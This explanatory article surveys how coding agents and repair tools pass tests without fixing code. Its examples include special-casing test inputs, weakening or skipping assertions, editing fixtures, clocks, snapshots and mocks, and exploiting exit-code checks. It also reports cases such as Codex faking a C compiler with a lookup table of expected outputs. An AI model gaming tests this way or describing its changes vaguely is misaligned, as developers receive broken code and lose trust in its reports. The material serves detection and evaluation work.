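# When coding agents satisfy tests by changing the world instead of the code

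## What a test result depends on, and which parts an agent can change

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop to finish a programming task. Developers often give an agent a program with failing tests and tell it to make the tests pass. The agent can do that by repairing the program or by changing something else the result depends on: the tests, the data they read, the settings, the software that reports the result, or a live service. Either way, the output reads "passed". Passing without a repair is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training or evaluation measure in a way its designers did not intend.

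This problem predates language models. Automated program repair tools search for a change to a faulty program and usually accept the first one that passes the tests. Since GenProg and similar tools appeared in about 2009, researchers have had to deal with programs that pass their tests but are still wrong. Much of their vocabulary also applies to agents. However, their tools edited only source code, whereas a coding agent has a command line and can change most of what a test run reads.

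### The parts of a test run

A test feeds an input to a program, runs it and checks the output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return true for leap years. If it returns false for 1900, judging that answer requires knowing that 1900 was not a leap year, because century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. The oracle is whatever decides the right outcome of a test. It can be an expected value in the test file, a reference program, or a person.

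Most tests also need some preparation. The documentation of *unittest*, Python's built-in testing library, calls this preparation and the clean-up after it a fixture, and gives temporary databases, directories and server processes as examples. Here a fixture means the data and state that a test sets up or reads before it checks anything. Fixtures are part of the environment, which is everything a test run reads besides the program and the tests: settings, installed packages, the clock, files, databases and services. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, draws the same boundary in set notation. S is everything that can change a program's observable behaviour, and I is the inputs a tester supplies on purpose. The rest, S without I, includes platform settings, database contents and the states of devices.

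Finally, a test result depends on the harness, the software that runs the tests and reports whether they passed. The harness can report the wrong result even when every test is good. Some harnesses check only a program's exit status, the number it returns to the operating system when it stops. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that this number is informative only if it faithfully reflects the tests' assertions. A check for something easier to achieve than correct output, such as exiting without an error code, is a weak proxy for correctness.

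Put together, a test result is

v = J(run(P, T, E))

where P is the program, T the tests with their expected values, E the environment, J the harness and v the verdict. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, built a forerunner of this formula. Their model has sets of programs, specifications, tests and oracles, and an oracle in it is a predicate over pairs of a test and a program. It has no separate term for the environment or the harness. That omission does little harm as long as whoever repairs the program leaves both alone.

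A coding agent receives a test verdict v many times during a task and uses each one to guide its next edit. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, describe the usual loop, in which the agent inspects the code, proposes a patch (a change to the code), runs the tests and revises. They counted test runs in 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub projects, and found an average of 8.8 per task, ranging from 2 to 19 depending on the agent and the model.

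The developer wants this loop to change P so that some requirement R holds, with T, E and J serving as measuring instruments. The literal objective is much looser, since any change that makes v a pass satisfies it. R is not in the formula and enters only through the expected values that somebody wrote into T, which are stored in files on the same disk as the program.

### A coupon that fails on its last day

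Suppose a shop issues a coupon, SPRING10, that is valid through 31 March. The programmer wrote a strict comparison, so the code wrongly rejects the coupon on 31 March itself.

```python
def is_valid(coupon):
    return today() < coupon.expires

def test_last_day():
    coupon = load_fixture("SPRING10")   # expires 31 March
    assert is_valid(coupon)             # the test clock reads 31 March
```

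Because 31 March is not before 31 March, `is_valid` returns false, the assertion fails and the harness reports a failure. At least six changes would make the test pass, and the table lists them with the results of two further checks. The first check restores the original tests, environment and harness, and keeps only the agent's change to the code. The second does the same and adds a test for another coupon, VIP20, which is also valid through 31 March.

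| Change | Part altered | Originals restored | Originals restored, VIP20 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the comparison to `<=` | P | pass | pass |
| Return true whenever the coupon is SPRING10 | P | pass | fail |
| Move the expiry date in the fixture to 1 April | E | fail | fail |
| Set the test clock back to 30 March | E | fail | fail |
| Reverse the assertion, so that it demands a refusal | T | fail | fail |
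| Skip the test | T or J | fail | fail |

Only the corrected comparison does what the shop promised. The branch for SPRING10 is special-casing, which is code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers only for them. It lets SPRING10 customers through on 31 March but turns VIP20 customers away, and it means SPRING10 never expires. After any of the other four changes, the shop still refuses everybody on the last day.

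Reviewers of real agents look for much the same things. In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) gave three programmers a rubric of thirteen signs of an unearned pass, including skipped tests, weakened assertions, fixture data changed so that the failing case no longer arises, altered clocks, narrowed test-runner settings and hardcoded outputs. The programmers found 7 unearned passes in 800 runs. This low count is a poor guide to agents that can edit the test folders, because the system blocked patches from touching them.

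### Why one check is not enough

Call the program as the agent leaves it P′. Restoring everything else means computing J(run(P′, T, E)). If the agent only moved the expiry date, set back the clock, reversed the assertion or skipped the test, then P′ is P, and the restored run repeats the original failing run, so nobody has to work out which of the four the agent did. The SWE-bench harness works similarly. Lin and colleagues describe it as applying the agent's patch in a clean container and running the tests chosen for that task. The argument assumes that the same program gives the same verdict each time, so flaky tests, which can pass or fail on identical code, weaken it.

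In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the agent Codex CLI rewrote working code in 20 of 80 runs to match an instruction file that conflicted with it. The experimenters then restored and reran each project's original tests, which failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one case, the agent had replaced a data type that the tests import. The agents were following instructions they had found, so a failed rerun is evidence that the code's behaviour changed, but it doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

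Restoring the tests does not remove special-casing, because the special case is in P′. The restored test uses SPRING10, the branch matches SPRING10, and the test passes. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) observed this in *ImpossibleBench*, where the tests contradict the written specification, so every pass is unearned. In one setting, they reverted any edited tests before scoring. Agents could then no longer pass by editing the tests, but they could still pass by special-casing. A test with an input the branch does not match, such as VIP20, would expose the special case.

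Testing a new coupon doesn't replace restoring the environment, either. Suppose the agent set the clock back to 30 March, and a reviewer adds the VIP20 test without resetting it. On that clock, VIP20 also has a day left before it expires, so the strict comparison accepts it and the broken program passes both tests. A reviewer therefore needs to rerun the program against the original T, E and J to deal with tampering, and to add new cases to deal with a wrong program that fits its tests.

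### Plausible patches, correct patches and adequate tests

Program repair researchers have terms for the gap that the second coupon reveals. A plausible patch is a program change that passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. A correct patch meets the actual requirement, including in cases no test covers. Patch overfitting means passing the tests used to select a patch while failing the requirement those tests are meant to check. The SPRING10 branch is an especially clear example of overfitting.

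A patch is plausible only relative to a particular set of tests, so evaluators like to keep held-out tests, which the agent neither sees nor gets feedback from while working. Lin and colleagues found that, among the tasks two commercial agents failed in the official SWE-bench evaluation, 81 to 100% had patches that passed the checks the agent itself chose to run, depending on the configuration.

Evaluators also compare a patch with the gold patch, the developers' accepted fix. Textual similarity is a bad criterion because the same fault often has several good repairs. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed syntactically from the developers' version. The kind of edit does not show whether a patch is correct either. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) lists replacing one comparison operator with a similar one (`>=` for `>`) among its wrong fixes, but in the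 coupon example the same kind of edit is the correct patch.

How far a pass can be trusted depends on test adequacy, meaning how much of the required behaviour a test suite exercises and checks. Coverage is the share of lines or branches that run during the tests, so it measures only what the suite exercises. The coupon test has full coverage of `is_valid`, which has one line. Deleting the word `assert` from the test would leave coverage at 100%, but the test would then fail only if the code crashed, because nothing would check the result.

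Mutation score measures how well tests check a program's behavior. A tool makes many small breaking changes to the program, each producing a separate broken version called a mutant, and the score is the share of mutants that make some test fail. For example, the tool could change the corrected line, `today() <= coupon.expires`, by replacing `<=` with `<`, `==` or `>=`, or by replacing the whole condition with "true". The test on 31 March, the day the coupon expires, fails only for `<`, so the score is one in four. Adding a test that the shop accepts the coupon on 30 March catches `==` and `>=`. Adding another that the shop refuses it on 1 April catches "true", which makes the score four in four.

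Incorrect code can still pass even that suite. Code that returns true for SPRING10 on 31 March and otherwise keeps the old strict comparison passes all three tests. The mutants did not reveal this because each was a small change to one line, and a change that small can't produce a branch written around the test data.

Staats and colleagues point out that a mutation testing score depends on the tests and the oracle together, so a stronger assertion can raise it without any new input, as the `assert` example shows. A simpler version of mutation testing puts the original bug back and checks whether the tests fail. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, an automated judge does this in 4.8% of evaluations, mostly when an agent's own tests look suspiciously simple.

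### Where the expected answer comes from

All of this assumes that the shop should accept the coupon on 31 March. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge whether an output is right. It is mild for the coupon, because the printed terms include "through 31 March", but most programs have no such written statement for most of their behaviour.

Barr and colleagues compare real test oracles with an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. A real oracle D is sound if D(a) implies G(a) for any behaviour a, so it never passes anything wrong. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so it never fails anything right. An oracle that accepts everything is complete but useless, and skipping a test has much the same effect. Soundness is harder to achieve. Staats and colleagues consider it rare in practice because an oracle usually observes only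 some of a program's outputs and stored state, and misses faults in the rest.

A test result also depends on the basis for its expected value. Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by what one would cite to defend the verdict, such as a written specification, an earlier version of the program or the current code. An oracle taken from the current code catches later changes but accepts any bug already there. If a tool had generated the coupon test by recording what `is_valid` currently returns, the expected answer for 31 March would be a refusal, and the correct patch would fail the test.

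*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one engineer's oracle, or idea of the right answer, may differ from another's, and for practical purposes it leaves the decision to whoever wrote the code change. When an agent wrote the change, the agent has a say in the standard for its own work.

### Saying what must stay the same

"Make the failing test pass" specifies a result but not what the agent may change to achieve it. Logicians call the general difficulty the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969. *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) explains that moving a block does not normally change its colour or the position of other blocks, but a formal description of the move must include or imply those facts, and nobody wants to list everything that stays the same. *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida,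 Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) applies the problem to software. If a specification describes only the state a procedure should bring about, a procedure can satisfy it while damaging something else.

The remedy is a frame condition, which states what a program or agent may change and implies that everything else must stay as it was. For the coupon, it could be "change only the body of `is_valid`". That rules out moving the expiry date, setting back the clock, reversing the assertion and skipping the test. It still allows the SPRING10 branch, which is inside the permitted function.

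Researchers now write such conditions into prompts. In *EnvOpt* (2026), one agent prepares a working environment for another. The first agent may only add to the environment, and every existing file must remain "byte-for-byte unchanged". If it builds a validation helper to run tests, the helper must fail when those tests fail.

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) uses an agent to install a project's dependencies so that its tests can run, and its prompt states that some of the tests should fail. The agent may not edit the source, and it may not pin or downgrade a package "to make a test green". Choosing package versions is a normal part of installation, so whether a version change breaks the rule depends on the agent's purpose, which a list of changed files does not reveal.

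### When the test or the fixture is what needs repair

Sometimes it is right to edit something other than the program. If the shop had sold the coupon as valid until 31 March, with that day excluded, the strict comparison would be correct and reversing the assertion would be the repair. If somebody had mistyped the date in the fixture and the coupon really ran through 1 April, changing the date would fix one mistake, but the comparison would still be wrong on the new last day. If the shop had stopped taking coupons, skipping the test could also be right. Each of these edits would be identical to one in the table of six.

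Developers routinely make this judgement. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026) built a repair agent for use inside Google. In *Catching Developers in the Flow*, they write that a failing test may call for a change to the program or to the test, and their prompt lets the agent update expected values. The agent has also proposed disabling a failing test, which was unhelpful. Agents often edit tests in ordinary work too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports a changed test file in 37% of 1,259 performance fixes by agents. The environment can also be the right thing to change. For example, one *SWE-Cycle* task requires a new search limit in the project's container settings.

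A rerun against the original tests and environment would reject some of these legitimate repairs along with the bad ones. When a change fails the rerun, a person still has to find out what the requirement was and whether the agent had permission to edit the file. An honest description of the change makes that much easier. A developer who reads "expiry date in the fixture corrected to 1 April" can check it against the coupon's printed terms in a minute, but may well approve the same edit without reading it if the description is "fixed date handling".

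## Incomplete tests and weak checks: wrong code that passes

A wrong program can still pass even when the original tests, environment and harness are restored. The tests may be incomplete, as the single SPRING10 test was, or the check may be a weak proxy for correct output. Program repair researchers documented both problems in 2015, when they re-examined patches that their field had counted as fixes. Both problems have since appeared in code written by language models.

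### How GenProg searches for a patch

GenProg takes a faulty C program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes how it searches for a fix. GenProg finds the statements that the failing tests execute and confines its edits to those. It then creates a population of random variants of the program, each made by deleting a suspect statement or copying in a statement from elsewhere in the program. It never writes a new statement. The rationale for copying is that programs repeat themselves, so logic that is wrong in one place is probably right somewhere else.

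GenProg runs the tests on each variant and scores it with a weighted sum of the tests it passes. Variants with higher scores are more likely to survive into the next round, where GenProg combines and mutates them to produce new ones. The search ends when a variant passes every test or when time runs out. Because the search depends heavily on chance, users normally run GenProg several times with different seeds.

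The score gives this search very little guidance. Suppose a program fails one of its ten tests. The only possible improvement is from nine passes to ten, so a variant one edit away from the right repair scores no better than one with an irrelevant change. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) notes that most bugs in GenProg's main benchmark have only one failing test, and that the evolutionary search can then easily become random. RSRepair, a related tool that tries random single edits, reportedly found patches faster and with fewer trials.

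A random search is likely to hit on a simple edit first, and few edits are simpler than deleting a statement. Suppose the shop had written its coupon rule as a check that turns customers away:

```python
def redeem(coupon):
    if today() >= coupon.expires:
        return refuse()
    return discount(coupon)
```

The right repair changes `>=` to `>`. GenProg could make that change only if a suitable line already existed elsewhere in the program. Deleting the whole `if` statement takes one edit and also makes the test for 31 March pass, but the shop would then accept the coupon forever.

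### Two correct fixes out of 55

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs, including PHP, Python and the image library libtiff. Qi and colleagues applied the published patches, ran the patched programs on the test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones.

GenProg accepted 414 patches for the 55 defects, but 304 of them gave a wrong output on at least one of the tests it had used to accept them. The other 110 were plausible, meaning that they passed those tests, and they covered 18 defects. Only five patches, covering two defects, were correct. Faulty checking therefore explains most of the gap between the reported result and the real one. The rest comes from the 105 patches that passed their tests but were still wrong.

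Although many looked complicated, 104 of the 110 plausible patches were equivalent to a single edit that removed functionality, either by deleting a statement or block or by inserting a `return` or `exit` that skipped the code after it. Qi and colleagues traced this to a common pattern in which one test exposes a fault in a feature and no other test uses that feature. Removing the feature then removes the fault without making any test fail.

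The patches removed functionality that users would have missed. One defect in libtiff was a badly written check for integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The test suite had a case where the check reported an overflow by mistake, but no case with a real overflow. The patches removed the check, which brought back a known security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Other patches left the compression program gzip unable to decompress non-empty files, or stopped PHP from setting array elements to whole numbers.

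An earlier study had found that people could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues suggest that this result is less surprising given that most of the patches only delete code.

Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, was built to show how much the more elaborate search was contributing. It takes the 500 statements it ranks as most likely to be involved in the fault. It first tries forcing an `if` condition to be always true or always false, then inserting an early `return`, then deleting statements. It accepts a patch if the program gives the correct output on every test input. Kali never had to try more than 1,700 candidates for a defect, and when it found a patch it usually did so within tens of minutes. The table compares it with GenProg, RSRepair and AE, a third tool from the same family.

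| Tool | Defects tried | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | not applicable | 27 | 3 |

Kali cannot add any logic, yet it did at least as well as the other three on both counts. Passing these tests was therefore poor evidence that a tool could do more than delete code. Deletion is occasionally right, and for two of Kali's three correct patches, the developers' own fix also only removed an `if` statement. Even a wrong deletion can be useful to a programmer, since Kali's patches often changed the same line or function that the developers later changed.

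Qi and colleagues judged that 36 of the benchmark's 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of behaviour rather than bugs. But GenProg's developers had chosen the benchmark and meant it to be representative, so the critics had not picked hard cases. Results on Java programs were similar. Qi and colleagues cite an evaluation of GenProg, Kali and another tool in which the evaluators examined 42 plausible patches by hand and considered only 8 undoubtedly correct. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with corrected checks and tests that exposed its wrong patches, it eventually produced no patches.

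### Checks that do not look at the output

The 304 patches that failed their own tests were accepted because of weak checks, and libtiff is the clearest case. Each of its 78 test scripts runs one of the library's image tools. In 73 of them, the script checks only whether the tool finishes with exit code 0, which conventionally signals success. A patch that makes the tool stop early and report success passes that check, even if the image is wrong. GenProg produced 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them gave wrong output on the test inputs. Most of the rest of the 304 came from a fault in how the harness ran PHP's tests.

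As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, libtiff's own developers had written these scripts. They were probably good enough for human programmers. A programmer who breaks an image tool by accident will often make it crash, which changes the exit code, and a programmer who is trying to fix the tool has no reason to make it quit early. But an automated search keeps any change that passes, including one that makes the tool quit early.

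Adding inputs cures an incomplete suite, at least in part, but it does nothing for a weak check. A thousand more images would have made no difference to scripts that never compared an image with anything. The same goes for a case in Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests measured whether the numbers in the output were in order, that is, whether

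out[i] ≤ out[i+1] for every neighbouring pair.

GenProg made the sorting program always return an empty list. An empty list has no neighbouring items to be out of order, so it passed every test. The output of a sort must also contain exactly the same items as the input. The researchers presumably thought this too obvious to test, because no programmer asked to fix a sorting routine would throw the numbers away.

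Checks on resource use can also be weak. In another project, the scoring limited processor time to stop programs that would otherwise run forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, and because a sleeping program does no computation, they never reached the limit.

Lehman and colleagues also describe a program that deleted the files holding the expected outputs, which is tampering rather than wrong code that passes its tests. They gathered their stories by asking for surprising results, so the collection doesn't show how often such cases occur. In each of these cases, the researchers eventually got working programs by changing the scoring or forbidding the behaviour.

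### Measuring overfitting with a second set of tests

Qi and colleagues judged correctness by studying each patch, which is slow and open to dispute. The same year, Smith and colleagues instead used a second test suite that the repair tool never saw. They needed many faulty programs with two independent sets of good tests, and found them in an introductory programming course at the University of California, Davis. Students there had submitted 998 distinct faulty versions of six small programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

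The instructor wrote one test suite from the assignment's description, without referring to any code. The researchers generated the other by running KLEE, a tool that finds inputs that reach each branch of a program, on the instructor's solution. They then gave GenProg and RSRepair the instructor's tests and scored the resulting repairs on the generated ones. They made 62,240 repair attempts with each tool, using 778 faulty programs, four sizes of training suite and 20 random seeds.

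GenProg found at least one patch for 60% of the programs. By definition, each patch passed all the tests used to build it, but the median patch passed only 75.0% of the held-out tests (mean 68.7%). RSRepair did about the same (median 75.0%, mean 72.1%). For programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them, so a programmer with a nearly working program might have been better off not using them.

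Patches generalised better when the tools had more of the training suite. They did much worse when Smith and colleagues swapped the suites, giving the tools the generated tests and testing the patches on the instructor's. The generated tests reached every branch of the reference solution, so coverage alone doesn't make a suite a good guide for repair. The instructor had instead chosen one input of each kind that the description treats differently.

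The students overfitted too. Their grade depended on how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, and they saw that number after each submission, but not the tests themselves. Neither repair tool overfitted significantly less than the students did. Overfitting therefore doesn't require blind search, since people who understand the assignment also overfit when they revise their code against a pass count, even if they can't read the tests. However, these students were beginners, and the comparison doesn't extend to professional developers. Qi and colleagues found that the developers' own patches for large C programs were typically correct.

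### When a language model writes both the patch and the test

A language model avoids GenProg's most obvious limitations because it can write new statements and read a description of what the program should do. But a bug report from a real project usually comes without a test, so many repair systems have the model write one and then use that test to choose or improve a patch. The test then depends on the same interpretation of the report as the patch.

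*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) measured how misleading model-written tests can be, using the 449 tasks of TDD-Bench Verified, which is derived from SWE-bench. For each task, Agentless wrote a patch from the bug report and e-Otter++ wrote a test from it, with both systems using the same model. The researchers then ran the project's real tests, which neither system had seen.

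Where a patch failed the generated test, they also let the model try to reconcile the two. It could revise the code or the test, for up to 15 rounds. A score decided whether to keep each new pair:

score = ⅓ (the test fails on the old code) + ⅓ (the test passes on the new code) + ⅓ (share of changed lines that the test runs)

The first two terms are each 1 or 0. None of the three terms refers to the bug report, so a patch and a test based on the same misunderstanding can get full marks. The table shows how many patches passed the generated test but failed the withheld ones.

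| Model | Before refinement | After refinement | Among the newly passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) | 14 of 22 (63.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) |

The last column is the most informative because it isolates the patches that passed only after the model revised them using the test. More than half were wrong. Selection may explain part of this, since the first patch and the test had disagreed on these tasks, and such tasks are probably harder than average. The real gain was small in any case. For Claude, eight refined patches passed the withheld tests, but one of those tasks had already been solved and two other tasks went from solved to unsolved, for a net gain of five.

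One of the failures concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Its administration pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The generated test checked one ordinary value. After refinement, the patch converted values to JSON, and if the conversion failed it displayed the placeholder for an empty field. The withheld test includes a value that cannot be converted, and passes only if the page shows that value anyway. With the refined patch, a field containing such a value would look empty to an administrator.

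Hiding the test did not solve the problem. When the researchers told the model only whether its patch had passed, fewer patches passed the generated test, but 8 of Claude's 14 and 11 of GPT-4o's 16 still failed the withheld tests. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with what Smith and colleagues found among students, who also saw only pass counts.

Ahmed and colleagues then gave the models the project's real tests for the bug. Of the patches that passed, 13 of 223 from Claude and 22 of 194 from GPT-4o broke something that the project's older tests covered. The researchers did not try to determine whether weak code or weak tests were responsible for the cases in any of these counts, because that would have required studying each one by hand.

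The rate also depends on how the repair system works and how the rate is calculated. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) found patches that passed the system's own test for the bug but failed the real tests in 17 to 26% of the tasks that SWE-agent patched, and in only 4 to 5% of those that Agentless patched. SWE-agent lets the model decide what to do next, while Agentless follows fixed steps. Ahmed and colleagues also used patches from Agentless, but their rates are several times higher. They divided by the number of patches that had passed a generated test, whereas Ceka and colleagues divided by all patched tasks, and the two studies used different test generators. Both used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

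### Visible tests and larger programs

Models make heavy use of any test they can see. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five small and mid-sized models 148 hard programming tasks, with and without the tests used to score their answers. The models solved 15.5 to 24.4% of the tasks on the first attempt without the tests and 37.2 to 54.7% when they could see the full set, a range that includes runs where the prompt forbade using the tests. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since a test can clarify a vague task description. Because the visible tests were also the scoring tests, the pass rate alone can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to other inputs.

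Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, kept the two apart. Their benchmark has 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole program from a written specification. The smallest is a parser for JSON files, for which the reference version has about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent can run a visible suite that tests each feature separately. A held-out suite tests the same features in combination, and the specification warns that the program must handle such use. The measure is the gap

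Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed).

Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, so the held-out tests were much better at distinguishing one agent from another. Claude Code's average gap between visible and held-out scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points across the three search strategies used to guide it. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. Large gaps were also more common on large programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, size is only a rough predictor of the gap (R² = 0.21).

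The most extreme case came from a task to write a C compiler. The agent Codex ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored what they printed in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each source file in the table and produced a program that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. This works like the SPRING10 branch, but with one entry for each test. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

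Deliberate tricks like this were rare. A more typical failure was a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written a separate piece of code for each kind of query, and each piece worked on its own. The database failed on a query that joined two tables and then grouped the result by a column from the second table, because the grouping code couldn't access the columns the join had added.

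Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but the label hardly fits the database, and they say themselves that the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. The database is an unfinished program whose visible tests were too easy to show that it was unfinished. Combining features is also harder than implementing each one, so an agent that had never seen a test might show a similar gap between the two suites. The gap is best read as a measure of how much a visible pass rate overstates a program's quality. The agent's motives make little difference to a developer deciding whether to use the database.

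### Attacking a benchmark's own tests

The studies of language models discussed so far treat some set of withheld tests as the standard, but those tests are incomplete too. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by human reviewers, runs only certain tests for each task. Wu and colleagues report on an audit called PatchDiff, which ran all of each project's tests on 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and found that 68 failed. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an estimate that the benchmark overstates the share of tasks solved by 6.2 percentage points on average. Wu and colleagues explain that PatchDiff's estimate of this inflation extrapolates from 77 suspicious patches that people examined by hand. The examiners judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

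These figures describe patches that systems happened to submit, not how easily wrong code could pass if someone were trying to get it through. That matters for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model is rewarded when its code passes the tests, because the model may learn to write whatever the tests let through. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from Django or the astronomy library Astropy.

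Rajan gave an attacking model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and told it to write up to three patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. A text comparison removed passing patches that copied the gold patch. A second model then wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs to compare the remaining patches with the gold patch. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch.

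The text comparison turned out to be necessary. Even under orders to write something wrong, the attacker sometimes handed in the correct fix, especially when it had not seen the gold patch and the fix was short. The first version of the audit lacked this comparison and put the rate for the weaker attacker at 28.6%. The version of November 2026 gives these figures:

| Attacking model | Tasks that accept a patch differing from the gold patch | Tasks where it differs on an input the bug report states |
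|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer measure of wrong patches, because a patch that differs from the gold patch only on inputs the report never mentions may be a legitimate alternative. Other patches are clearly wrong. An Astropy patch skipped the new behaviour only when it detected that one of two particular test functions had called it. A Django patch applied security settings only when the file names matched those in the test.

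The rate of hackable tasks more than doubled from one attacker to the other, although both faced the same 49 tasks with the same tests. A task counts as hackable only if a given attacker finds a wrong patch within its allowed attempts, which depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the tests. Wrong patches exist for almost any finite test suite, because one can take a correct program and add a branch that misbehaves on an input that no test uses. An attacker with unlimited skill and time would therefore score close to 100% against nearly every benchmark, however good its tests were. A measured rate shows how hard wrong patches are to find for a particular attacker, given its information and number of tries.

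The rate also depended on what the attacker was given and how many runs were counted. Withholding the gold patch cut the stronger attacker's rate to 32.0%. Counting a task as hackable if any of its three full runs succeeded raised the total from 28 or 29 tasks to 35. To find out whether a benchmark's tests have improved, a maintainer therefore has to use the same attacker, with the same instructions and number of attempts, before and after the change. A low rate from an old model is little evidence that a newer model's rate would also be low.

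A hackability rate also doesn't show how often an agent submits wrong code when nobody has asked it to. To estimate that, Rajan examined 873 patches from a public collection that developers had used to train a coding model, each included because it had passed its tests. A model reviewing the patches judged 60 of them, or 6.9%, to be wrong fixes, and further reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%. No human checked the verdicts. Some of the wrong fixes checked for the test's inputs, as the SPRING10 branch does. Another removed the encryption and signature checks from a service that issues login tokens, much as GenProg's patches had removed the overflow check from libtiff.

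## Editing the tests, their data and the expected answers

In one experiment with GenProg, text files held the correct outputs, and a program scored better the closer its own output came to them. Lehman and colleagues recount that after several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, though all of them were still visibly broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and from then on the scoring function gave full marks to it and every other program.

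Two faults made this possible. The scoring function treated a missing answer file as a perfect match, presumably because it found no differences when it had nothing to compare. The program under test could also write to the place where the answers were kept, which allowed it to delete them. If a missing file had counted as an error, the researchers would have noticed the deletion at once. The rivals benefited because they shared the same files.

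Restoring the original files and rerunning the tests exposes most tampering. It would not have been enough here, because the program itself deleted the files and would have deleted the restored copies too.

GenProg found this trick by chance. A coding agent can open the test file, see which line fails and change it.

### Five things an agent can edit

The most direct target is the assertion. An agent working on the coupon test can reverse it, but it can also weaken it:

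```python
assert is_valid(coupon) is not None
```

This weakened assertion passes whether the shop accepts or refuses the coupon. It is harder to notice than a reversed assertion, which checks for the wrong rule and will fail as soon as somebody corrects the program. Nothing in the weakened assertion is false, so it will keep passing after the correction.

A skip marker leaves the test in the file but stops the harness from running it. Python's *unittest* lists skipped tests separately and still reports the run as successful. The marker usually includes a reason, such as "unreliable at month end", but the harness accepts any text there.

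Changing a fixture value can make more than one test pass while the bug remains. Suppose the suite tests the coupon on 30 March, 31 March and 1 April, and the agent moves the expiry date from 31 March to 1 April. The later date offsets the error in the strict comparison, so the program accepts the coupon on the first two days and refuses it on the third, and all three tests pass.

Snapshots are stored copies of a program's output, which a test compares with the current output. The shop might have a snapshot of the checkout page showing the discount for a customer using SPRING10 on 31 March. The broken program displays "coupon expired" instead, so the test fails. Testing tools usually offer a command that replaces old snapshots with the program's current output. Running it makes "coupon expired" the expected answer. Developers routinely use this command after deliberate changes to a page,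 and a reviewer may see dozens of updated snapshots with one wrong answer among them.

A mock is a stand-in for a real component. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, explain that developers use mocks to replace things like databases and web services, which makes tests fast and repeatable. The coupon test already has a stand-in of this kind, the test clock. Trouble starts when the mock replaces the very thing the test should check:

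```python
def test_last_day():
    coupon = load_fixture("SPRING10")
    with patch("shop.is_valid", return_value=True):
        assert shop.is_valid(coupon)
```

The test now confirms only that the stand-in returns true, as the line above told it to. The real function never runs.

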